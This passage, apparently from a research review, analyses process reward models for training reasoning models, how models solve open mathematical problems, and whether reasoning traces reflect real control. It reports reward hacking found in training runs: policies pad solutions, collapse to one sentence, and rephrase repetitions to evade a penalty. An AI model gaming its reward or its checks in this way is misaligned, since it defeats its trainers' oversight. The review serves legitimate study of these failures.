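Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the reward hacking to this sum, and illustrate it with a wrong nine-step solution from their training runs, in which the first three steps set out the approach and the other six carry it out. They propose valuing a solution by its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets that score, and later steps get no credit.

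| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all the actual work less likely, even though the work is what the problem requires. Under the new rule, planning earns nothing extra and padding can't raise the total. (In practice, the team used a smooth approximation to this rule.)

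With this change, training on PRM scores alone raised the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy's average over five benchmarks from 39.5% to 48.3%, the same as training on answers. (The paper gives 49.3%, but its five listed scores average 48.3%.) The policy also reached the same accuracy on MATH with only about 30% as many updates. This is good evidence that human step labels can teach a policy something useful. However, the team reports the best saved version of each policy, which would be hard to identify without an answer key.

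Reward hacking still began after about 270 updates, and it happened in every run that used only PRM scores. Scoring a solution by its weakest step may even encourage short responses, because they have fewer steps that could score badly. Tiwari and colleagues also used this rule with Qwen's PRM, and the model they trained ended up writing a single sentence.

Supplying answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from one benchmark with 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Answers didn't always prevent collapse. In a run where the process rewards counted double, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still reached the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried marking such solutions as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself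 in slightly different words.

The weakest-step rule does little to reward a promising approach. If a solver chooses a good approach and then makes an error, the rule penalises the opening steps as much as the error. Among solutions without errors, it hardly distinguishes a direct one from one with a long detour. The process advantage verifiers of Setlur and colleagues can reward a good opening even when the attempt later fails.

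### Rewarding changes in score

Gao and colleagues' remedy for padding, which they call Delta, rewards each step with its own PRM score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are added up, the later scores cancel, and each step is credited with its own score alone. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the first step's credit is

(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.6 = 0.9

The policy also gets a reward for the right answer, which replaces the PRM's score for the final step. Adding more lines no longer increases the credit of the earlier ones.

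Progress is the score after a step minus the score before it, but Delta can subtract the next score instead. The score before a step is the same whichever step the policy takes, so leaving it out doesn't change which step training favours. In the earlier example, the policy has a 20% chance of success, a useful substitution raises the chance to 55%, and an idle rewriting leaves it unchanged. If the PRM measured value perfectly, Delta would credit the substitution with 0.55 and the rewriting with 0.20. The gap of 0.35 equals the gap between their advantages, so Delta can reward promise if the PRM measures it.

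Gao and colleagues' PRM measured it only roughly. It learned whether any of eight continuations succeeded, which in this example would happen almost 100% of the time after the substitution and 83% of the time after the rewriting. That leaves less than half of the gap. Their second remedy, Clip, can remove the rest. It replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.8, both steps get zero. Most steps then earn nothing, and only those that the PRM considers likely failures lose reward. Clip therefore turns the PRM into a detector of bad steps.

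The two remedies together worked best, with 31.4% on MATH against 30.6% for training on answers alone. Adding the step scores changed the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by less than half a percentage point for all six policies the team trained. The scores seem to have made the policies somewhat more reliable on problems they could already solve, but there is little sign that the policies found new approaches.

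### Comparing wrong solutions with each other

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method, PROGRS, deals with wrong solutions that score well. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the method subtracts the average PRM score of the wrong solutions from the score of each wrong one. The flawed argument that scored 0.736 then gets a bonus of only 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093, and a wrong solution that scored below average gets a penalty. Right solutions keep their full PRM scores. The reward for training is

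how the answer compares with the group's + λ × adjusted PRM score

where λ sets how much the PRM counts. Wrong solutions can therefore gain from the PRM only at the expense of other wrong solutions.

A policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on 500 MATH problems with this method and 67.8% without the subtraction. Training on answers alone gave 69.7%, even with twice as many solutions per problem. A policy with 7 billion parameters beat an answer-only run on three benchmarks but did worse on three others, including problems from the 2023 AMC competition, where it scored 57% and the answer-only run scored 66%.

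Subtracting the average only from wrong solutions removes a push towards wrong answers. This explains the gain of seven points better than the researchers' argument that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. Their argument would be true if they subtracted one average from all the solutions to a problem. When they did this with four solutions per problem, accuracy on MATH was 63.8% instead of 74.1%.

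PROGRS could teach something about approaches when every solution to a problem is wrong, because the PRM's ranking alone then drives learning. If the PRM ranks a good approach with a late error above a hopeless one, the policy shifts towards the better approach, but if it scores the more fluent solution higher, the policy learns fluency instead. The method also combines the step scores into one number for the whole solution, so the policy gets no signal about which step was promising.

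Another part of PROGRS may penalise sudden insights. It divides the solution into groups of three steps and lowers a group's score if its step scores vary a lot. Three steps scored 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 have an average of 0.43, but the penalty reduces this to 0.23. That pattern could come from noise or from a solver who was stuck and then found the key idea, like the volunteers in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment who felt no closer until they had the answer. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on MATH from 74.9% to 71.8%, so noise was probably the more common cause on these problems.

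### Updating the PRM during training

A fixed PRM can't adjust when a policy discovers a weakness in it. PRIME, a method from 2025, keeps retraining the PRM. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes how to get step scores from a model trained only on whether final answers are right. The score for any piece of text is proportional to

log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

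Each step's score is the natural log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. A step that is 1.5 times as likely under the trained model scores about 0.41, and one that is half as likely scores about −0.69. The step scores add up to the score of the whole solution, so a trainer can fit the total to the answer labels and then calculate a score for each step. Further training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no improvement.

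The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains how PRIME uses these scores. The policy writes a batch of solutions, and a program checks their answers. The PRM trains on the same batch, and the policy's reward combines the updated step scores with the answer results. If the policy starts to write a phrase that scores well but leads to wrong answers, training on those answers should lower the phrase's score. PRIME also addresses part of DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, because the PRM needs no new step labels.

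PRIME's step scores resemble advantages more than an ordinary PRM's do. Their running total acts as a forecast of how the solution will turn out, and each step's score is the change in that forecast. But Kazemnejad and colleagues' value networks showed that a good forecast of the result doesn't guarantee a good choice of step. Cheng and colleagues list a PRIME-trained policy at 48.9% on their five benchmarks, against 48.3% for their own policy trained on answers. The two policies were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show whether the step scores helped.

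Gao, Cheng, Rezaei Ravari and their colleagues mainly report how often the trained policies reach the right answer, so their results don't settle whether these remedies teach judgement. A researcher could test this by training two policies on the same answers, giving step scores to only one, and comparing the approaches they choose on unfamiliar problems.

### Without an answer key

The remedies that kept training stable all used final answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, a reward designed for a single problem whose answer is 117. A correct answer gets 1.0 regardless of the PRM's score for the steps, and 118, which results from a known oversight, gets 0.6. Other responses get the PRM's score, minus 0.3 if they repeat themselves without making progress. Whoever writes such a reward has to know the answer and the mistakes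 solvers tend to make.

This is a serious limitation for the safety case, because the work Ought most wanted help with often has no answer to check. Using outcomes to correct the step scores also brings back some of the incentives that process supervision was meant to remove, which is why MONA keeps outcomes out of the overseer's approval. In research without an answer key, trainers could still have people check samples of the policy's work and retrain the PRM on what they find. But those people would have to recognise approaches that only look promising, after the policy has had a lot of practice writing them.

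## Whether reasoning that looks expert is steered like an expert's

When Dr. G noted that his semigroup proof lacked an identity element, the comment changed what he did next. Reasoning models make many comments on their own work, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let me check". Some of these may also change what the model does next. Others may be phrasing the model picked up in training, and a PRM receives the same words in both cases.

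### Coding traces with Schoenfeld's categories

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, sorted sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, into the activities that Schoenfeld used for his recordings. They labelled 38 of the solutions by hand, 3,087 sentences in all. To Schoenfeld's six activities they added monitoring, for sentences such as "But wait, hold on." On a held-out part of the data, GPT-4.1 gave the same label as people 80.5% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. GPT-4.1's most common error was labelling analysis or calculation as verification.

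In these traces, planning tends to lead to implementing, and exploring to analysing. The researchers think this aligns strongly with human behaviour, but they present no human data. SAT questions are also too routine to reveal much about control. The labels describe what a sentence looks like, so "But wait, hold on" counts as monitoring even if nothing changes afterwards.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, covers 15 models, 100 olympiad-level problems and 410,991 sentences. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, with a kappa of 0.83 against human labels for 7,067 sentences. The table shows how four of the models divided their text, excluding sentences that state the answer.

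| Activity | DeepSeek-R1 | Small model imitating R1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Analysing | 30.8% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 13.0% |
| Planning | 5.7% | 4.2% | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Implementing | 36.4% | 34.4% | 40.8% | 65.8% |
| Exploring | 9.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Verifying | 10.2% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

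The two models on the right work rather like Schoenfeld's students, who picked an approach and carried on with it. Reasoning models go back and forth between exploring, monitoring and verifying, which looks more like the mathematician he studied. But their traces also follow a regular course that the mathematician's work did not obviously share: analysis fades gradually, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases towards the end. Shares of text are hard to compare with Schoenfeld's charts, which record minutes, because a silent minute produces no text.

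A similar mix of activities doesn't imply similar skill. The small model in the table, which has 1.5 billion parameters, divides its text among the activities almost as DeepSeek-R1 does. Yet in tests by two other teams, it solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.3%. The small model may just know less mathematics, but the mix of activities doesn't reflect the gap. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the same categories and finds that the mix hardly changes when training makes a model's traces shorter.

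Models also don't always check their work most where it is most needed. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B devoted 10.5% of its text to verification on olympiad problems and 55.9% on primary-school problems. Easy problems need little calculation, so a fixed amount of checking takes up a larger share of the text, but an expert would probably check them less. DeepSeek-R1 did not show this pattern.

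Li, Fan and colleagues also looked for sequences associated with right answers in 500 traces from five models. Right answers were more common when exploring led to monitoring or fresh analysis, and less common when exploring took up much of the trace or led straight to an answer. Good control would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty, because easier problems need less exploring and models solve them more often.

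*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that most self-verification in reasoning models is about logical validity, so "Let me check" usually introduces a test of whether a line is true. Schoenfeld's third question to his students, how the work would help them, is about whether an approach is promising. A model can verify every line without addressing that question.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge, and had models solve the same problems. The models most often began building a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved. In both groups, successful attempts started with identifying the relevant features and constraints. When people went wrong, their reasoning became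 incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed coherent when it was wrong, so a reader has fewer signs of a mistake.

Instructing the strongest models to follow the order of successful traces raised their accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points. They could evidently work in that order but didn't on their own. Weaker models did worse with the same instructions. None of the tasks were mathematical, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models choose a proof.

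### Right habits, wrong answers

Reinforcement learning improves some models much more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) traced part of the difference to how the models reasoned beforehand. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a target number that varies. Both models did poorly at first, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

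To test whether these habits mattered, the researchers first trained Llama to imitate solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the solutions it had imitated displayed the habits but reached the wrong answer. Imitating solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%, so longer solutions alone were not enough. Training on general mathematical text rich in these habits also worked, whereas similar text without them helped little.

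In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They repeated the training with the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers, and again with correct traces they had damaged in various ways. They averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

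| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5% |

A PRM that checks correctness would reject most of the traces with random digits, yet the model learned nearly as much from them as from sound ones. Replacing every digit, however, cut the score to 2.7%. The borrowed steps did the most harm, although each came from a correct solution. The model needed traces in which each step responded to the one before. Backtracking, for example, makes sense only after something has gone wrong. But shuffling also disrupts the ordinary order of an argument, so these results aren't only about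 control.

The experiment also produced clear cases of imitation. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used reflective words 45 times as often as before but scored 53.5%, less than it scored without training. After training on shuffled traces, it began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider.

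The two studies can be read as showing that imitating the form of expert reasoning teaches a usable skill. The 32-billion-parameter model improved through imitation alone, with no reward for right answers, even when every trace it imitated had failed. A model that learns to try something else when it gets stuck has learned part of what Schoenfeld's students learned.

The other reading is that the form only gives outcome training something to reinforce, since such training cannot reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks. Llama made its gains during reinforcement learning. When the examples contained all four habits, this training strengthened verification and backtracking while the other two faded, so success on the puzzle determined which habits survived.

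Li, Cao and colleagues' results can also fit this reading if imitation mostly brings out ability the model already has. On olympiad problems, their trained model did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of these problems in eight attempts, gained little from imitation. The habits may let a model fit several attempts into one trace, which helps only if one of them is likely to work. Testing Llama's choices in Countdown after the imitation stage but before reinforcement learning would help decide between the readings.

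### Leaving a good idea too early

Schoenfeld's students stayed with bad approaches for too long, whereas reasoning models often seem to abandon promising ones too early. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and found that wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones and changed direction 418% more often. In one wrong response, QwQ identified early on that two equations described ellipses and that setting them equal was a way forward. It then dropped this idea, went through 24 others, and guessed.

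Hard problems could cause both the wrong answers and the changes of direction. So the researchers had two other models judge whether each idea in a wrong response could have led to the right answer. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one idea that could have.

That figure is probably too high, because long responses give the judges many chances to be wrong. In a check on 55 bad ideas, the judges approved about 18%. If such mistakes were independent, a response made up of six bad ideas would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved (1 − 0.82⁶). The real chance is probably lower, because mistakes about the same problem are unlikely to be independent.

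Making the model continue with an idea is a better way to find out whether the idea would have worked. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this wherever a model changes direction. They give it the question and the idea it was about to abandon, make words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to write, and let it finish. If it reaches the right answer, they train it to prefer this continuation to what it originally wrote.

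Across four models, this shortened traces by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The models trained only on mathematical problems but also improved on programming, by 2.9 to 11.4 points. The training signal is close to what someone teaching control would want, because it concerns the decision to stay with an approach or leave it, and depends on what happens after staying.

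However, the researchers discard every case in which staying with an idea fails. The training data therefore contains no examples where leaving was the right choice, so the model may have become more persistent in general without getting better at recognising promising ideas. Persistence alone would help if models change direction too often. If the trained models still dropped hopeless ideas as readily as before, that would be evidence of judgement.

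*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and uses a PRM to score the idea the model has just abandoned. If the score exceeds 0.7, the program returns to that idea and inserts a passage beginning "Wait, this seems like a promising idea." With this method, the 2025 AIME score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates R1 rose from 20.0% to 36.7%. It would be striking if a PRM could recognise promising ideas this well.

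The details make that doubtful. Three other PRMs, including one trained on PRM800K, raised the score only to between 21.1% and 24.8%. On the 2024 AIME, changing the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71 removed nearly all of the small model's gain and left three of the five models scoring lower than with no intervention. An ability to spot good ideas would not depend on a 0.01 change in the threshold. The researchers also describe their method's AIME scores as averages over 32 runs, but every score they report for it equals a whole number of problems out of 30. That would be very unlikely for averages, so the scores may come from single runs.

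### Learning to wander

Imitating another model's traces can also teach a model to change direction too often. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the same set of about 500,000 problems. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained four smaller models on each set separately. All four did better with the gpt-oss traces, three by about five points and Llama-3.1-8B by 21. Training for longer or allowing longer responses didn't remove the gap.

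The researchers attribute the difference to how the two teachers explore. DeepSeek-R1 often switches to another idea before pursuing the last one far, while gpt-oss mostly follows a single line of deduction. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces picked up its habit and often got stuck in side branches. Deleting random steps from the training traces severely hurt models trained on gpt-oss's traces but had very little effect on those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, which suggests that many of DeepSeek-R1's steps were redundant. Removing the traces with the most frequent branching improved results by an average of 3.6% across five benchmarks.

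This last result is the most convincing, because the two teachers differ in many ways besides branching. However, the filter may also have removed some of the hardest problems. DeepSeek-R1 can probably switch between branches often and still succeed because it can identify a good branch when it reaches one. A weaker model that copies the switching doesn't acquire that ability, so even a trace that ends in the right answer can be a poor example of how to control reasoning.

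Models sometimes make the students' mistake too. In Li, Fan and colleagues' data, long uninterrupted runs of implementation were associated with wrong answers, though less strongly than a high proportion of exploration was.

### Backtracking without words

Control of the reasoning need not appear in the text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can process a question repeatedly before writing anything. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and, after each of 30 rounds of processing, recorded the answer it would give if it stopped there. On a question about how starfish are classified, its leading answer was "fish" at first and later changed to "echinoderm".

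Cui and Ye count a case as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three rounds and another then takes over and remains the final choice. Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Huginn also took longer to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible.

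Changing between four given answers is much simpler than giving up an approach to a proof, and this result comes from one small model. But Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar in Countdown. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until one worked. It was still rejecting failed attempts, but there were no remarks for a PRM to score. If step feedback rewards written reflection, it may teach such a model to add comments it doesn't need, and a developer who sees more reflection may think that control has improved.

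### Editing the remark

Several of these experiments interfere with reflective text. Li, Cao and colleagues removed it from training data, and scores fell by 3.3 points. Peng and colleagues suppressed it while the model was writing, and their method relies on models often reaching the right answer without it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues inserted it, and their models then changed direction less often, so a written remark can probably affect what the model does next. But they also rewound the trace before adding the remark, and all three teams measured right answers or the number of changes in direction. To tell whether reflective text controls a model's reasoning or only imitates an expert's, a researcher would have to record which approach the model takes.

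Suppose that a model working on tan 100° + 4 sin 100° has rewritten sin 100° as 2 sin 50° cos 50°. It then writes that the new angle is no easier to work with, and returns to the original expression. The researcher could cut the trace off just after the remark and prepare four versions:

- with the remark as the model wrote it
- with the remark deleted
- with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place
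- with a remark that the new angle looks promising

The model would continue each version 100 times. Someone who doesn't know which version a continuation came from would note whether the model goes back, stays with 50° or tries something else. Continuations in which the model immediately writes the deleted remark again would need to be counted separately.

If the model goes back about 80% of the time in every version, the remark doesn't cause it to go back. The model may have decided without words, as Huginn does, or may go back out of habit. If it goes back 80% of the time with the remark and 50% without it, the remark influences the choice. With 100 continuations per version, the standard error of the 30-point difference is about 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

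A model might follow any remark in its trace, even a false one, so the remarks' influence on its reasoning would not be enough to show control. The researcher would also have to check whether the model's own remarks are right. To do this, they would take many points where the model comments on its progress, make it stay with its approach in some continuations from each point and abandon it in others, and compare the success rates. An expert's discouraging remarks would come mostly at points where abandoning the approach works better.

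Repeating both measurements before and after training on step scores would show whether the training improved the model's choices or only made it write more remarks of this kind.

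## What AI work on open mathematical problems shows about judgement

Open problems are the hardest test of whether current AI systems choose and drop approaches well. Unlike competition problems, they may have no known solution, and it can take weeks to find out that an approach is hopeless. Even a system that does well on them may have learned good judgement in some way other than process supervision.

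### Six failures and a seventh attempt

*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) records an AI system's choices in unusual detail. In the underlying problem, the solver is given a table of numbers, assigns a plus or minus sign to every row and column, and multiplies each entry by the signs of its row and column to make the total as large as possible. Finding the best signs is very hard for large tables. An easier version replaces each sign with a vector of length 1, and each product of two signs with the inner product of two vectors. Its maximum is at least as large as the original's, and the Grothendieck constant, K_G, is the largest possible ratio of the easier version's maximum to the original's. Mathematicians had known only that K_G lies between 1.6769 and 1.7822.

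An upper bound comes from a rounding scheme, which turns the vectors back into signs without losing too much. How good a scheme is depends on how strongly the signs agree when the vectors have inner product t:

H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + …

Ideally, this would be a steep straight line, with a large b₁ and nothing after it.

The team's system ran from 16 June to 24 July 2026. A reasoning model (GPT-5.5-Pro, later GPT-5.6-Sol) chose directions and developed arguments, while a coding agent ran the computations. Written reports carried results from one session to the next. People left about 40 instructions in a file that the agents read as they worked. The system ran for about 240 sessions and made 2,091 calls to the reasoning model, which cost roughly $5,400.

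The system first looked for better rounding schemes. In sessions 12 to 17, it tried six ideas, and all failed because anything that reduced b₃ also reduced b₁. It recorded each failure and then began a seventh variation.

The operators then told the system to stop looking for a better scheme and try to prove that no scheme could do much better. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had shown that mixtures of such schemes can get arbitrarily close to K_G, so a limit on all schemes gives a lower bound on K_G. The instruction contained no new mathematics. The original problem statement had already suggested this approach, and the system's failures were the evidence for it.

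The system soon proved a limit for two-dimensional schemes, then got stuck again. It spent fourteen sessions trying to extend the result to all dimensions and to mixtures. In each session it proved something in a special case, and the reports recorded these results as progress. The system had also calculated that even a crude general limit would beat the old lower bound, but it kept sharpening the two-dimensional limit. The operators told it to stop and spend several sessions on theory.

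The key idea followed almost at once. The earlier attempts had used conditions that fail when schemes are mixed. But the coefficients b₁ and b₃ of a mixture are averages of the coefficients of its parts, so a linear inequality that holds for every scheme also holds for every mixture. The system proved that

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6

In the ideal case of a straight line, b₃ is zero, so the slope b₁ can be at most 11/12. A line with slope b₁ gives the bound π/(2b₁), so this bound is at least 6π/11, about 1.7136. Other recent work had raised the old lower bound by only about 10⁻¹².

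This inequality belongs to a family, and the system tended to pursue the strongest one it could prove. In a third intervention, the operators told it to finish one proof before looking for a better one. It had a full write-up about a day after finding the key idea, and Li and colleagues have since verified the proof themselves.

### What the directives supplied

Li and colleagues conclude that the system was "exceptionally strong at technical execution" but much less reliable at research judgement. It often rethought the problem well when someone told it to, but it didn't recognise when it should. They compare this with the difference between having a strategy and knowing when to use it. Schoenfeld found something similar in students who knew enough to solve a problem but never reconsidered their approach.

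The first two directives partly served the same purpose as Schoenfeld's question about how a step would help. There would have been no good answer to that question for another variation on a failed scheme or a sharper two-dimensional limit. However, the operators also told the system where to go next, while Schoenfeld left that to the students.

Poor records caused some of the system's mistakes. In session 44, it announced an improved upper bound that it later had to withdraw. The bound relied on a quick numerical test that was safe only for exploration, but this warning was missing from the summaries. The system had proved a condition in session 8 that would have ruled the bound out, but it lost that proof too and eventually had to redo it. Poor records can't as easily explain why the system didn't connect the six failed schemes, because it had recorded all six.

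This evidence comes from one project, described by the people who steered it. They did not repeat the run without directives, so nobody knows whether the system would have changed course on its own after the seventh variation or the twentieth. Stronger models have also appeared since.

### Results with little steering

OpenAI's results from the same year show what a model can do when nobody redirects it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 groups. That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial solutions. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results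 came from one prompt to one agent.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, while Li and colleagues' system ran for more than five weeks.

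One of these results settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. A certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions would have extended that result to fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need such a formula. An expert who recognised that the search for one was a dead end might have made the same choice. The finished proof doesn't show whether the model chose this approach early or only after trying the usual one many times.

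An earlier result also depended on an unexpected approach. In May 2026, an OpenAI model used a construction from algebraic number theory to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because the method is so novel. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no program that made it search through proof strategies.

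In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

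The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude collaborated on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced on 20 November 2026. Alpöge says that he set the general direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. Alpöge thus supplied much of the judgement about where to look, but Claude also made at least one bold strategic choice. The argument uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain far longer than Alpöge thought other mathematicians would have expected.

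In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that four machine checks of the 17-million-line Lean proof found no errors. His draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and doesn't yet prove thirteen of the statements it relies on, so it is too early to say which ideas were essential.

### What mathematicians have said about the ideas

In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI lacks a sense of smell for bad approaches. He meant something like the feeling that leads an expert to give up on an idea before its failure is obvious.

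The reactions to OpenAI's October release were mostly about good ideas. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected them within days. Roman Sauer wrote that two of the solutions were "deeply creative" and that both used a trick from his own work, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He said the two problems could hardly have been further apart. Tim Santens had considered one of the number theory results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". It is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the later proof has superseded it.

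Leech and colleagues suggest that this result may contain little that is original, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Seeing that two known methods can work together is still a choice of approach, and the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote on 8 October that nobody had imagined proving such a result without the full hypothesis.

Sauer and the others were judging finished proofs, which can show that a model found a good approach. But Tao's remark was about recognising bad approaches, which don't appear in a finished proof. The Grothendieck record does include bad approaches, and it supports Tao's remark at least for the models that Li and colleagues used, because those models needed a person to draw the lesson from six failures.

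Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The company did give the total of about 4,000, but Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a short summary of what the model had tried. The three-hour average doesn't cover the quasi-Riemann hypothesis result, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure. OpenAI also published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August. Willison (2026) noted that it gave a cost per problem but not the number of problems it had tried and failed to solve. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis lists the steps that led to the proof, but not the number of ideas that failed.

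### What a long search can hide

The number of attempts matters because a solver with poor judgement can succeed by trying often enough. Suppose one solver picks approaches that each have a 1% chance of working, while another picks approaches that each have a 20% chance. If the attempts are independent, the first solver needs 300 attempts to have about a 95% chance of solving the problem, and the second needs 14. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell which solver wrote it.

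Liu describes agents that recorded some of this search. One, Danus, solved a problem in combinatorics in about five days. It proved 3,157 facts, and the main theorem needs 499 of them. A later system, Pharos, found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry. It proved 273 facts and used four of them.

Some of the unused facts may still have helped by showing that a route would not work. Pharos explored seven main routes, and its final proof combined two of them. It also kept a list of routes with the status of each and what to try next, so the program around the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, partly controlled the search. This may have made a real difference, since experts had tried to guide the same model to a proof through its web interface and failed after many rounds. Pharos needed no intervention, the opposite of what happened with the Grothendieck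 constant.

The experts' knowledge was still useful. When Pharos started with expert hints about where to look, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 40% less than the nearly 20 hours it took without them. There was only one run of each kind, so some of that difference could be luck.

In another of Liu's examples, an agent called Rethlas took about five hours to refute one of two conjectures about the same family of polynomials. It didn't connect its construction to the other conjecture. Mathematicians turned the construction into a general method and used it to refute both. But the prompt had mentioned only the conjecture that Rethlas refuted, so the agent may have stopped because it had completed its task.

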